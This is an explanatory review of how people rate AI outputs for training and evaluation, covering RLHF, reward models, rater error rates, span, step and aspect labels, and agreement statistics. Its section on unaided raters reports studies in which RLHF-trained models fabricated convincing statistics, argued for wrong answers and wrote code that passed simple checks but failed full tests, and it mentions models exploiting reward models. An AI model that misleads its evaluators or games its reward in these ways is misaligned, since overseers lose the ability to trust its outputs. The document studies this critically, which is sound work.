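# Fine-grained rubrics, critiques and fact-checking aids for people who rate AI outputs

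## What raters do, where they err, and how an aid is tested

Human judgment shapes much of the final behaviour of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Developers pay or recruit people, known as raters, to judge a model's answers, then use those judgments to adjust the model. They also ask raters to compare a new model with the old one to find out which is better. Both uses depend on raters noticing what is wrong with an answer, which they often fail to do, so researchers have built aids to help them. Developers now let models do some of the rating too, but Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people's judgments still train and check those model raters.

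### From a rating to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard procedure, starts with a rater who reads a prompt and one or more answers and gives an overall rating. This rating is either one score for the whole answer or a choice between two answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a typical form. The rater sees two answers side by side, picks one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and can add optional notes.

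The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. When raters choose between two answers, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a noisy measurement of a hidden difference in quality (Wu, 2026, *Aligning to Illusions*). The reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). This probability is 50% if the scores are equal and about 73% if A scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

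In the last step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. People do not read most of these answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish between what the developer wants (say, correct answers), what a rater with limited time approves, and what the reward model scores highly. Training optimises for the last of these. If raters tend to approve confident nonsense, the reward model will tend to score it highly too, and the language model can raise its score by producing more of it.

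An overall rating also discards most of what the rater saw. Suppose a user asks when Apollo 11 landed on the Moon and what each of its three crew members did, and the model answers:

> Apollo 11, a mission still celebrated in films and songs, landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the surface. Michael Collins followed him shortly afterwards.

The last sentence is false, since Collins stayed in orbit. The answer also omits Buzz Aldrin, who did follow Armstrong, and the phrase about films and songs is irrelevant. Three raters might each give the answer 3 out of 5 for different reasons: one caught the error about Collins, another missed it but wanted Aldrin included, and the third only disliked the padding. The developer would have three identical scores, which don't show that the false sentence lost any points or that two of the raters believed it.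 A choice between two answers records even less, since the rater may pick this one only because the other is worse.

With enough ratings, a reward model may still learn to score false sentences lower, or it may learn something easier to measure. Wu trained reward models on a public set of preference data and swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of the pairs. When half the pairs were swapped, the labels carried no information, yet the scores correlated with answer length at 0.39, compared with 0.16 on clean labels. Vague instructions add to the problem. Many protocols don't state the criteria for a good answer and leave the reward model to infer them, according to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026). Words like "helpful" and "harmless" are not specific enough, because raters who share the same values can interpret them differently. For that reason,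 *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends separate ratings for separate qualities.

### How often unaided raters are wrong

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 475 people recruited through Prolific to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The raters could search the web. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. In a later round, when the pool had more practice, individual accuracy without any aid rose to 82.7%, so practice reduced the error rate by less than a third.

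In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF itself makes raters' mistakes more frequent, using small models that newer ones have since replaced. For reading comprehension they used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), cut down to two answer options each. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. For programming they used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. They had people judge the models' answers to 250 questions per task from before and after RLHF training. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it. No rater knew which version of the model had produced an answer, and raters earned more money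 for correct judgments.

RLHF raised the share of answers that raters approved by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely moved. The raters' own performance fell in all three set-ups:

| Set-up | Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
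| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Guessing between two options gives an error rate of 50%, so raters in the first set-up ended up doing worse than chance. Lower effort does not seem to explain the decline, since the programming raters spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But after training, the reading model fabricated more convincing statistics and argued more consistently for wrong options, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests a rater would think of while failing the full test suite.

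Researchers dispute how much of this comes from RLHF as developers normally run it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the reading passages so short that the model could not answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward model never saw the passage. A model trained this way cannot learn to answer correctly, so it is not very surprising that it learned to sound correct. They reran the set-up with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. When they restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but the exploitation did not return, which suggests that the original result also depended on other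 details of the set-up. Wen's team replied, in a response that Chandna and colleagues printed with a version of their critique, that such cuts are common in popular training software and that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate raters who have no time to check a long article.

Chandna and colleagues retested one of the three set-ups but did not repeat the part with human raters. Their critique greatly weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces misleading models to the extent reported. It does much less damage to the finding about human raters, which matters more for designing aids. The raters had the passage in front of them and still approved most of the wrong answers when those answers were well argued.

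Later work is consistent with this result, though none of it repeats the experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from evaluators, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language all became more frequent. That shows approval and misleading language rising together, which is not quite the same as raters failing at a task with a known answer. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on shortcuts such as length, formality and the number of citations.

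Raters also change their minds more often than the procedure allows for. When the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 pairs a second time, they preferred the same answer in 68% of them, and in only 58.6% of those where they had first called one answer "slightly" better. In Wu's experiment, fifty people chose between two answers and then explained their choice, but on some trials the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected. They missed 91% of 200 such swaps, and many went on to praise the rejected answer. Reasons written after a choice may therefore be a poor record of why the rater made it, and asking for comments at the end is a weak substitute for making the rater find the error first.

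### Four kinds of aid

With span labels, the rater marks the exact stretch of the answer that is wrong, such as the sentence about Collins. Aspect ratings and rubrics break up the overall judgment. With aspect ratings, the rater scores qualities such as correctness and completeness separately, and with a rubric, the rater checks the answer against a list of criteria, such as "names all three crew members". A critique is a written comment, usually from a language model called the critic model, that points out a specific problem for the rater to confirm or reject. An evidence aid shows the rater search results or quoted passages relevant to a claim, such as a page on who walked on the Moon.

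Span labels, aspect ratings and rubrics change what raters write down. Critiques and evidence aids give raters new material, some of which will be wrong. This can lead to over-reliance, in which raters trust the aid and make mistakes they would not have made alone.

### Measuring whether an aid works

The experiments commonly use five measures. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of known errors that the rater finds. Precision is the share of reported errors that are real; the rest are false problems, which some papers call hallucinated bugs. Accuracy is the share of all judgments that match the reference label, which the experimenters treat as correct. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent raters give the same label. Time per item is how long a rater takes to judge one item.

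The names of these measures vary confusingly between papers. Wen and colleagues' "false positive rate" is the share of wrong answers that raters approved, or 100% minus the detection rate. When it rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, the detection rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9%.

A test of an aid needs to report both detection and precision, because a rater who flags everything will catch every error. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, an OpenAI study of critic models for code, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) consistently found that critiques with more claims were more likely to catch the bug but also more likely to include a false problem. They also scored contractors alone, the critic model alone, and the two together. The model-only score is needed to tell whether the person still adds anything.

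The time an aid takes could be spent on more raters instead, so an aid that doubles the time per item should help more than adding a second rater would. The unaided raters of Jain and colleagues took about two and a half minutes per sentence, and pooling the judgments of five or six of them raised accuracy by 5.5 points. Some tasks take much longer, and the contractors of McAleese and colleagues took a median of about fifty minutes to review one piece of code.

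To see how the measures relate, suppose two raters read the same 100 sentences, 20 of which are false, and flag the ones they think are false.

| | Both flag it | Only rater 1 flags it | Only rater 2 flags it | Neither flags it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sentences | 8 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 20 |
| True sentences | 2 | 2 | 1 | 75 | 80 |

Two raters check the same 100 sentences, 20 of which are false. Rater 1 flags 16 sentences, of which 12 are false, so the detection rate is 12/20, or 60%, and precision is 12/16, or 75%. Rater 2 flags 12 sentences, of which 9 are false, so detection is 45% and precision is again 75%. Rater 1's accuracy is 88%, because the 76 true sentences left unflagged also count as correct. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a rater who flagged nothing would score 80%.

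The two raters give the same label to 92 sentences: 10 that both flag and 82 that neither flags. Much of that would happen by luck, since both leave most sentences alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Rater 1 flags 16% of sentences and rater 2 flags 12%, so two people flagging at random at those rates would both flag 0.16 × 0.12 = 0.019 of the sentences and both pass 0.84 × 0.88 = 0.739, for a total chance agreement of 0.758. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758), or about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

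The same raw agreement can therefore mean different things. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), people sorted 200 model errors into several categories and matched the labels of Codex, an OpenAI model, in 81.5% of cases. That is lower than 92%, yet kappa was higher, at 0.75, because chance produces fewer matches when several categories are in regular use. The published figures imply chance agreement of about 25%. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators marked all 400 items in one check as valid. Observed and chance agreement are then both 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero, and the paper leaves the kappa blank.

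Kappa in this form requires two raters who both label everything. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing labels, and on a numerical scale it can count a gap of four points as worse than a gap of one. It is α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement), where expected disagreement is calculated by pooling everyone's labels and drawing two at random. In the example, the pool holds 28 flags and 172 passes, so two random draws differ 24.2% of the time. The raters differ on 8% of sentences, so alpha is 1 − 0.08/0.242, again about 0.67. A negative alpha means that raters disagree more than they would by chance, usually for a systematic reason.

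### Agreement, accuracy and the reference label

Neither statistic uses the true/false column. In the example, both raters missed the same seven false sentences, and those seven agreements raise kappa just as correct judgments do. If both raters trust long answers with many citations, they will agree, wrongly, on bad answers of that kind. An aid can raise agreement in the same way, because two raters who see the same mistaken verdict from a model may well both accept it.

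Low agreement can reflect real differences of opinion as well as rater error. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists use a shared rubric to score 360 model responses to mental-health prompts on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses and not from who scored them, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the common minimum of 0.40. On one factor, alpha was −0.203. The psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm, yet in interviews each gave a coherent account of what a good response should do. For instance, one put safety first, while another cared more about keeping the person engaged. A developer who used their average score as the reference label would be measuring raters against a judgment that none of the three would defend.

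Even when a question has a plain factual answer, somebody has to supply the reference label. Jain and colleagues took the majority label from three raters with special training in fact-checking, and dropped every sentence that any of the three thought needed no assessment. They looked through some of the labels and found them very accurate. This is careful work by the standards of the field, but it still treats a two-to-one vote as truth. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 human labels that had already passed quality control and found 26% of them wrong, though these were labels on research papers, not model answers. The recheck relied on output from a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the 26% figure is open to some doubt.

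Wrong reference labels distort results in a predictable direction only if the errors are independent of the rater's mistakes. Suppose 5% of the reference labels on a two-way question are wrong. A perfect rater scores 95%, and a rater who is right 90% of the time scores about 86% if their mistakes are independent of the reference errors. But if the second rater makes all the same mistakes as the people who wrote the reference, they also score 95%. An aid that corrected those shared mistakes would lower the rater's measured accuracy.

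McAleese and colleagues partly avoided this problem by planting the errors. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, to describe each bug, and to check that a critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts. Because the experimenters knew each bug was there, they could measure how often it was detected. Precision was still hard to measure, because the code may contain other, genuine bugs, and a person has to decide whether each further complaint is real. The planted bugs were also more severe on average than natural ones and harder for people to spot. The natural bugs in the study were skewed towards ones people can spot, since they came from answers in which a rater had already caught the problem. Neither set includes errors that no rater has ever caught. There seem to be many such errors. When contractors re-checked answers that a first rater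 had called flawless, they marked down 24% if they had a critique reporting a problem, compared with 6% in a separate re-check without critiques.

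## Marking errors sentence by sentence

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected span labels from raters and then trained a language model on them, so their experiment covers both the rater's work and its value to the developer.

### How raters mark an answer

The questions came from ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions whose reference answers run to about 65 words. Raters saw the question, some Wikipedia passages, an answer written by a person, and an answer from T5-large, a small model that newer ones have long since replaced. They then did three things:

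1. They highlighted each faulty stretch, keeping it as short as possible, and labelled it irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the passages, unverifiable or incoherent. For a repetition they also entered the earlier text, and for an inconsistency the passage sentence that contradicts it.
2. They looked for missing information. Nobody can highlight words that aren't there, so raters marked the passage sentence that contains them and noted whether the answer lacked part of the answer proper or only background.
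3. They rewrote the answer with as few changes as possible to remove the problems.

In the Apollo 11 answer, a rater would mark the phrase about films and songs as irrelevant and the sentence about Collins as inconsistent, then point to a passage that says Aldrin walked on the Moon.

Two raters each labelled 300 of the answers. They seldom chose exactly the same start and end for a span, so Wu and colleagues moved the labels onto fixed units. A unit counts as faulty if a marked span overlaps it. The size of the unit depends on the problem:

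| Problem | Unit | Raters gave the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence, cut at commas and semicolons | 83% |
| False or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

These are raw percentages, which don't correct for chance agreement as kappa does. Across the training data, raters found fault with nearly half of the sentence parts and called 75% of the answers incomplete. If the two raters used the labels at those rates, kappa would be roughly 0.66 for irrelevant text and 0.60 for missing information. That is decent agreement, but the raters were a select group. The researchers reviewed about 70 attempts at a qualification test by hand and kept 15 people.

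Marking errors took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, the same as collecting overall preferences from the same raters. Wu and colleagues conclude that span labels cost no more than preferences, but this holds only per question. Span labels cost about four times as much per answer, because raters read only one answer to each question when marking spans but compared four, in six pairs, when giving preferences. Both tasks were much cheaper than having a person write a good answer, which takes about 15 minutes.

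### From marks to rewards

Wu and colleagues trained three reward models on the labels, one for each row of the table. The relevance model gives each part of a sentence +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one. The factual model does the same for each sentence. The completeness model gives the whole answer one number on an open scale. During reinforcement learning, the language model receives each reward at the token that ends the unit in question:

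reward at token t = Σ (w × R, for every unit that ends at t) − β × log(P_now / P_start)

Here R is a reward model's output and w is its weight, which is 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. P_now is the probability the model being trained gives the token, and P_start is the probability the model gave it before reinforcement learning began. The last term penalises drift from the starting model, which keeps the text fluent. β is 0.3 in this experiment, so a token that has become twice as likely loses 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.21, of reward.

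Leaving the drift penalty aside, and supposing that the completeness model gives the Apollo 11 answer −0.8 for leaving out Aldrin, the rewards are:

| Text ending at this point | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 11, | +0.3 | | | +0.30 |
| a mission still celebrated in films and songs, | −0.3 | | | −0.30 |
| landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969. | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.80 |
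| Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the surface. | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.80 |
| Michael Collins followed him shortly afterwards. | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.24 | −0.44 |

The answer's total reward is 1.16. Standard RLHF would give a single reward at the end of the answer, and training would require many other answers to identify which words raised or lowered it. Here the padding and the false sentence each reduce the reward at the point where they occur.

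The model can also gain by adding true padding, because a true but irrelevant sentence with no commas earns 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. The paper's results fit this. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight to 0.2, the average answer grew from 99 to 110 tokens, and when they raised it to 0.4, the average fell to 75. When they removed the relevance model, answers on the development set grew from 102 to 179 tokens, mostly because the model copied from the passages. Removing the factual model instead produced short, direct answers that were more often invented. Raters' labels don't supply the weights, so the developer has to choose ones that balance these tendencies.

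In a side experiment, Wu and colleagues tested the effect of reward placement separately from the effect of distinguishing kinds of error. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write less toxic text, using an existing toxicity detector and no new labels. The average worst-case toxicity fell to 0.081 when the detector scored each sentence by how much it changed the toxicity of the text so far, compared with 0.130 when it scored only the finished text. So some of the benefit comes from placing rewards at the right point in the text, whether a person or a program does the judging.

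### Did the marks produce a better model?

For the question-answering task, the same raters marked errors in answers to 200 test questions. The model trained on span labels made fewer factual errors than the one trained on overall preferences, and wrote less irrelevant or repetitive text. Training on preferences had made irrelevance and repetition worse than before reinforcement learning. Raters judged the span-trained model's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and the preference-trained model's in 9.5%, with ties in the rest.

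The overall comparison was much closer, with raters judging the span-trained model better in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and tied in 45%. On 200 questions, that means 61 wins and 49 losses, a gap that luck alone would produce about one time in four. This comparison matters most because it is the only one that doesn't use the error categories the span-trained model was trained on. The evidence supports the claim that training on span labels reduces the kinds of errors labeled, but it only weakly supports the claim that people prefer the resulting answers.

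The model trained on preferences was also a weak baseline. Its reward model predicted the raters' choice in only 57.2% of pairs, not far above guessing, while the completeness model was right in 70.9%. Wu and colleagues take the difference as a sign that overall judgments are more ambiguous. They may be right, but the completeness pairs could also be easier to predict because they were built automatically, by checking how much of the corrected answer's source material each answer covered. The study doesn't show how span labels would compare with a larger or cleaner set of preferences.

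### Step labels in mathematics

Mathematical solutions are already divided into steps, and one wrong step usually ruins the rest. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, therefore had people label each step of solutions written by a version of GPT-4 as positive, negative or neutral. Raters knew the correct final answer but did not see a reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step. Raters have to find the first mistake anyway to judge whether a solution is sound, so recording where it occurs adds little work.

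The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. OpenAI admitted only raters who matched its own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions, then kept checking them with hidden test items. When choosing solutions to label, it favoured those that the current reward model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, since these were sure to contain an error the reward model had missed. In a simulation with smaller models, this selection method made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

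The step-level reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies the results. A solution whose three steps score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.30 gets 0.29 overall, and the low third score shows where the likely error is. Multiplication also penalizes long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.98 each come to only 0.67. When this model chose among up to 1,860 attempts at each of 500 competition-style problems, 78.2% of its choices were correct. On 234 questions from more recent exams, with 100 attempts each, it chose correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

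These two reward models had trained on different solutions, which makes them hard to compare fairly. Lightman and colleagues also compared smaller models trained on identical solutions, and the ones trained with step labels did better at every amount of data. However, the labels in that comparison came from the large step-level reward model, because human labels cost too much. The paper used reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that writes them. It therefore shows that step labels make reward models better at judging mathematics, but leaves open how much the model that writes solutions would improve if it were trained with them.

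Developers have since moved away from human step labels because of their cost. *ScalePRM* (2025) points out that 800,000 labels covered just 12,000 problems, and replaces them with the pooled verdicts of many automatic checks. Another common method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it succeeds. People then audit a sample of the automatic labels. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), reviewers changed 46 of 450 automatic step labels (about 10%), but they may have let some errors stand because they started from the existing labels. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which applies step labels to a model that searches for documents before it answers, the research team agreed with the labelling model on 84% of steps in 50 runs.

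An automatic judge that scores each step is still a reward model, so a language model can learn to exploit it, just as it can exploit a judge that scores whole answers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this objection and proposes checking each step with a fixed program instead. These checks work only on steps written in a form that software can verify, which rules out most ordinary prose.

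### Error spans in translation

Translation researchers have marked errors in text for longer than most other researchers. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the standard protocol, a trained professional highlights each error, assigns it a category such as terminology or style, and labels it minor or major. A common formula subtracts 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor one. Trained experts can cost twice as much as ordinary bilingual raters and take longer over each passage, so marking a passage this way may cost up to ten times as much as giving it a simple score from 0 to 100.

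*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested a cheaper protocol, ESA. Raters still highlight errors and call them minor or major, but they don't categorize them, and they finish by giving the passage an overall score from 0 to 100. Seeing their own marks should help them score more carefully. The study compared ESA with MQM on English-to-German output from 12 translation systems and one human translator. Raters' median time per passage averaged 34 seconds with ESA and 49 with MQM, and ESA did not require specialists.

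ESA ranked the systems as well as MQM did, with both protocols ordering 94.9% of system pairs the same way as an earlier, very thorough MQM exercise. Agreement between raters looks better under ESA. The scores of two ESA groups had a correlation of 0.48, against 0.28 for two MQM groups. But the MQM groups used different software and saw the translations in a different order, and one marked seven times as many errors as the other, so the gap overstates the protocol's advantage. When the same raters returned after two months, ESA did better on ordinary correlation (0.40 against 0.19) but worse on Kendall's tau, which compares only the order of the scores (0.15 against 0.21).

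To test detection, Kocmi and colleagues also replaced part of some translations with random words, a very obvious error. MQM raters highlighted the random words 76% of the time and ESA raters only 56%. Yet ESA raters gave the damaged version a lower score in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for MQM raters. Many ESA raters evidently noticed the damage and lowered the score without marking it. A developer who wants to rank systems can accept this, but one who wants to train on the spans would lose almost half of these errors. For the same reason, scores calculated from the ESA spans alone matched the thorough MQM exercise less well than the raters' own overall scores did.

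Later protocols mostly try to make raters more consistent. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) shows raters several translations of the same text together and describes what each range of scores means. A score of 45 to 60%, for example, means that the text conveys the main ideas but needs substantial revision. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) has a rater review an existing set of error marks, and reports better ratings even when all the raters are experts. Similarly, *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) has a model mark the error spans before the rater starts.

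### Judging long summaries clause by clause

Marking small units should help most when the text is long. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% had no human evaluation of such summaries. Most of the rest asked for one score per summary. The paper compared this practice with clause-by-clause scoring on 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles. In clause-by-clause scoring, three raters decided whether the source supported each clause, and the summary's score was the share of supported clauses.

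On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters fell from 18.5 to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. When the researchers stopped the models from copying long phrases out of the articles, the drop was smaller, from 11.7 to 9.3. Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, so the practical benefit is that a developer can reach a firm conclusion with fewer summaries.

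Averaging causes some of this drop. If raters didn't read a 20-clause summary and simply called each clause supported with a probability of 80%, their scores would have a standard deviation of only about 9 points, because random differences between clauses largely cancel out. A small spread in the final score is therefore poor evidence that raters agree about particular clauses. The two methods also used different raters for the stories.

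Krishna and colleagues got better evidence in another part of the study, where they planted errors such as swapped names and negations in half of 100 clauses. Raters judged 93% of the clauses correctly, with a kappa of 0.71. Clause-level judgment can clearly work, at least for errors this plain. The study doesn't show how many more errors the finer method catches, because it didn't test the same planted errors on raters who gave one score per summary.

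Raters have more work as the number of clauses grows. When they judged a random half of the clauses, the summaries ranked in a similar order to the one from full ratings (Kendall's tau between 0.78 and 0.89), but the spread in scores grew by 30 to 40%. For the biomedical articles, judging 30% of the clauses or fewer left more spread than giving a single overall score. Highlighting the source sentences that seemed relevant to each clause saved time only at the start. Over the whole task, raters with automatic highlights were slightly slower (48 seconds per clause against 41) and no more accurate, and most said they had to read the entire source anyway.

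### Training on spans, with and without human marks

Wu and colleagues used span labels to train reward models. In *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024) trained translation models directly, without a reward model, on about 59,000 translations with MQM marks. The model learns to imitate the text before the first error. For an error span to which the model gives probability p, the loss is −w × log(1 − p), where w is 5 for a major error, 1 for most minor ones and 0.1 for minor punctuation. When w is 1, a span with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss and one with a probability of 1% adds 0.01, so training pushes the probability of error spans towards zero.

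The method applies this loss to the span as a whole because not every word in it is at fault. If a translation has "a blessing in disguise" where it should have "a blessing in adversity", the model may process "disguise" as "dis" and "guise". Only "dis" is a mistake, because "guise" is the sensible way to continue after it. A loss on the whole span lets the model lower the probability of "dis" and leave that of "guise" unchanged. After the first error, the method ignores everything except other marked errors, because the model should never reach that point.

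On English-to-German translation, this method beat every alternative the team tried with the same data, including imitating only the error-free translations and training on pairs of better and worse ones. On Chinese-to-English, it was always among the best. Since the data were the same, the gain comes from using the locations of the errors. However, the evaluation relied on two automatic measures, one of which had been trained on the same MQM data.

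Another approach tries to score sentences without anyone marking them. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, trained a reward model on ordinary preferences between whole answers. The model scores the text up to the end of each sentence, and a sentence's reward is the change in score it causes. If an answer's score rises from 0.4 to 1.1 after the second sentence and falls to 0.6 after the third, those sentences get rewards of +0.7 and −0.5. The model adds up the sentence rewards using learned weights, and training adjusts everything so that the totals predict which answer people preferred. The weights are essential because, if they were equal, the intermediate scores would cancel out and leave only the score of the complete answer.

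This reward model picked the better answer 2.7 percentage points more often than a standard one on RewardBench, a common test of reward models. A language model trained with it also won 58.5% of comparisons against one trained with the standard reward model, with another language model, DeepSeek-V3, as the judge. Correcting for answer length reduced this to 51.4%, so most of the advantage may have come from longer answers. The experiment did not include a check of the sentence scores against human judgments of sentences. A sentence could score badly because it is false, or because it resembles sentences in answers that people disliked for other reasons. Scoring sentences this way avoids the work of marking them, but it cannot recover errors that the people who gave the preferences never noticed.

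### What a marked span cannot show

Raters can't highlight text that is missing from an output. ESA gives them a special tag for missing text, while Wu and colleagues have them judge the whole answer, which puts the reward back at the final token. The LongEval score doesn't penalize omissions, so a summary that consists of one true clause would score 100%. This is a serious gap for chatbots, since three-quarters of the answers in Wu and colleagues' data were incomplete.

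Some errors appear only when sentences are read together. Suppose an answer reads: "Neil Armstrong walked on the surface. Michael Collins stayed in orbit. He also collected rock samples." The last sentence is true of Armstrong, but here "he" seems to mean Collins. A rater who judges that sentence alone sees no error. Others might mark "he", mark the whole sentence, or object to the order and mark nothing. Step labels are less prone to this problem because the rater judges each step in light of the earlier ones. A single mistake can also affect several places. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of a wrong German verb that also requires a different auxiliary, so raters mark the same error twice and double the penalty.

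Even when there is a clear error, raters disagree about where it is, both with each other and with their own earlier marks. When MQM raters marked the same translations again two months later, only 29% of their errors overlapped with the earlier ones by even a single character. Under ESA, a group of translators marked more than twice as many errors per passage as bilingual raters given the same instructions. Marking larger units hides much of this disagreement, but it gives one label to a sentence that may contain four facts and one mistake. Some evaluators therefore split sentences into separate claims.

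The rules for overlapping errors also affect how many errors of each type are counted. Raters in Wu and colleagues' study could give each span only one label, and irrelevance took priority, so a statement that was both false and irrelevant counted only as irrelevant. Factual errors made up 24% of the marked spans, but the share containing falsehoods was higher if any of the irrelevant spans were also false.

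True sentences that mislead in context are the hardest to mark. If a user asks who walked on the Moon during Apollo 11 and the answer includes "Michael Collins flew to the Moon on Apollo 11", many readers will draw the wrong conclusion. The sentence earns +0.5 for being true, and the most a rater can do is mark it irrelevant, for −0.3, so the model still gains. PRM800K has a neutral label that could cover such cases, but the paper describes it in two ways. In the main text, the label can apply to steps that are "subtly misleading", while in the summary of the raters' instructions it applies only to steps that are correct, reasonable and easy to check. Agreement is also weakest on judgments of this type. In *PRO-Step*, a stronger model that rechecked the step labels agreed with them closely on final answers (kappa 0.82), moderately on searches (0.52) and only slightly on reasoning steps (0.12),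 where the question was whether the step added anything new and useful.

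## Rating separate aspects on fixed scales and rules

In aspect rating, raters score each answer on several qualities, such as completeness. A rater may be able to say that an answer is incomplete even if they can't mark exactly where it goes wrong. The qualities are the same for every answer, so the developer can write one set of instructions for all prompts. The three raters who each gave the Apollo 11 answer 3 out of 5 for different reasons would now give three different sets of scores, provided that each judges each quality separately.

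### Five scales for every answer

The chip maker NVIDIA has published a well-documented series of datasets of this kind. The first, *HelpSteer* (2023), has 37,000 samples, each scored by one rater for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The second, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), kept the five qualities and had at least three people score each answer from 0 to 4. Only correctness and coherence measure separate merits, because helpfulness is effectively an overall rating, and complexity and verbosity describe an answer without measuring how good it is.

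About 1,000 raters in the United States, working through the data-labelling company Scale AI, scored two answers to the same prompt one after the other, which helped them use the scale consistently. If three raters' helpfulness scores for an answer differed by more than two points, two more people scored it. Wang and colleagues then kept the three sets of scores that agreed best, and dropped a prompt if the remaining helpfulness scores for either answer were still more than two points apart. Overall, they and Scale AI discarded about half of all ratings, which left 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

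They measured agreement with a weighted kappa that squares the gap between two scores, so a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one:

| Stage | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.465 | 0.472 | 0.169 | 0.293 | 0.342 |
| After changes to the process | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.387 | 0.416 | 0.536 |
| After dropping disputed prompts | 0.791 | 0.793 | 0.428 | 0.427 | 0.548 |

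The changes behind the middle row included clearer guidelines, for example on whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. But Wang and colleagues also removed raters who often disagreed with others and kept the three closest sets of scores, and such selection alone can raise agreement a lot. A follow-up, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), reported kappa for choices between the same pairs of answers. It rose from 0.489 to 0.843 when the researchers discarded outlying choices and disputed pairs, without changing the instructions. The final HelpSteer2 figures therefore describe the cleaned dataset, and the first row is a better guide to how far raters agree.

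The low kappa for coherence is less worrying than it looks, because kappa tends to be low when scores vary little, and most answers scored close to 4, with an average of 3.64. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that two raters' coherence scores differed by no more points than their helpfulness scores did.

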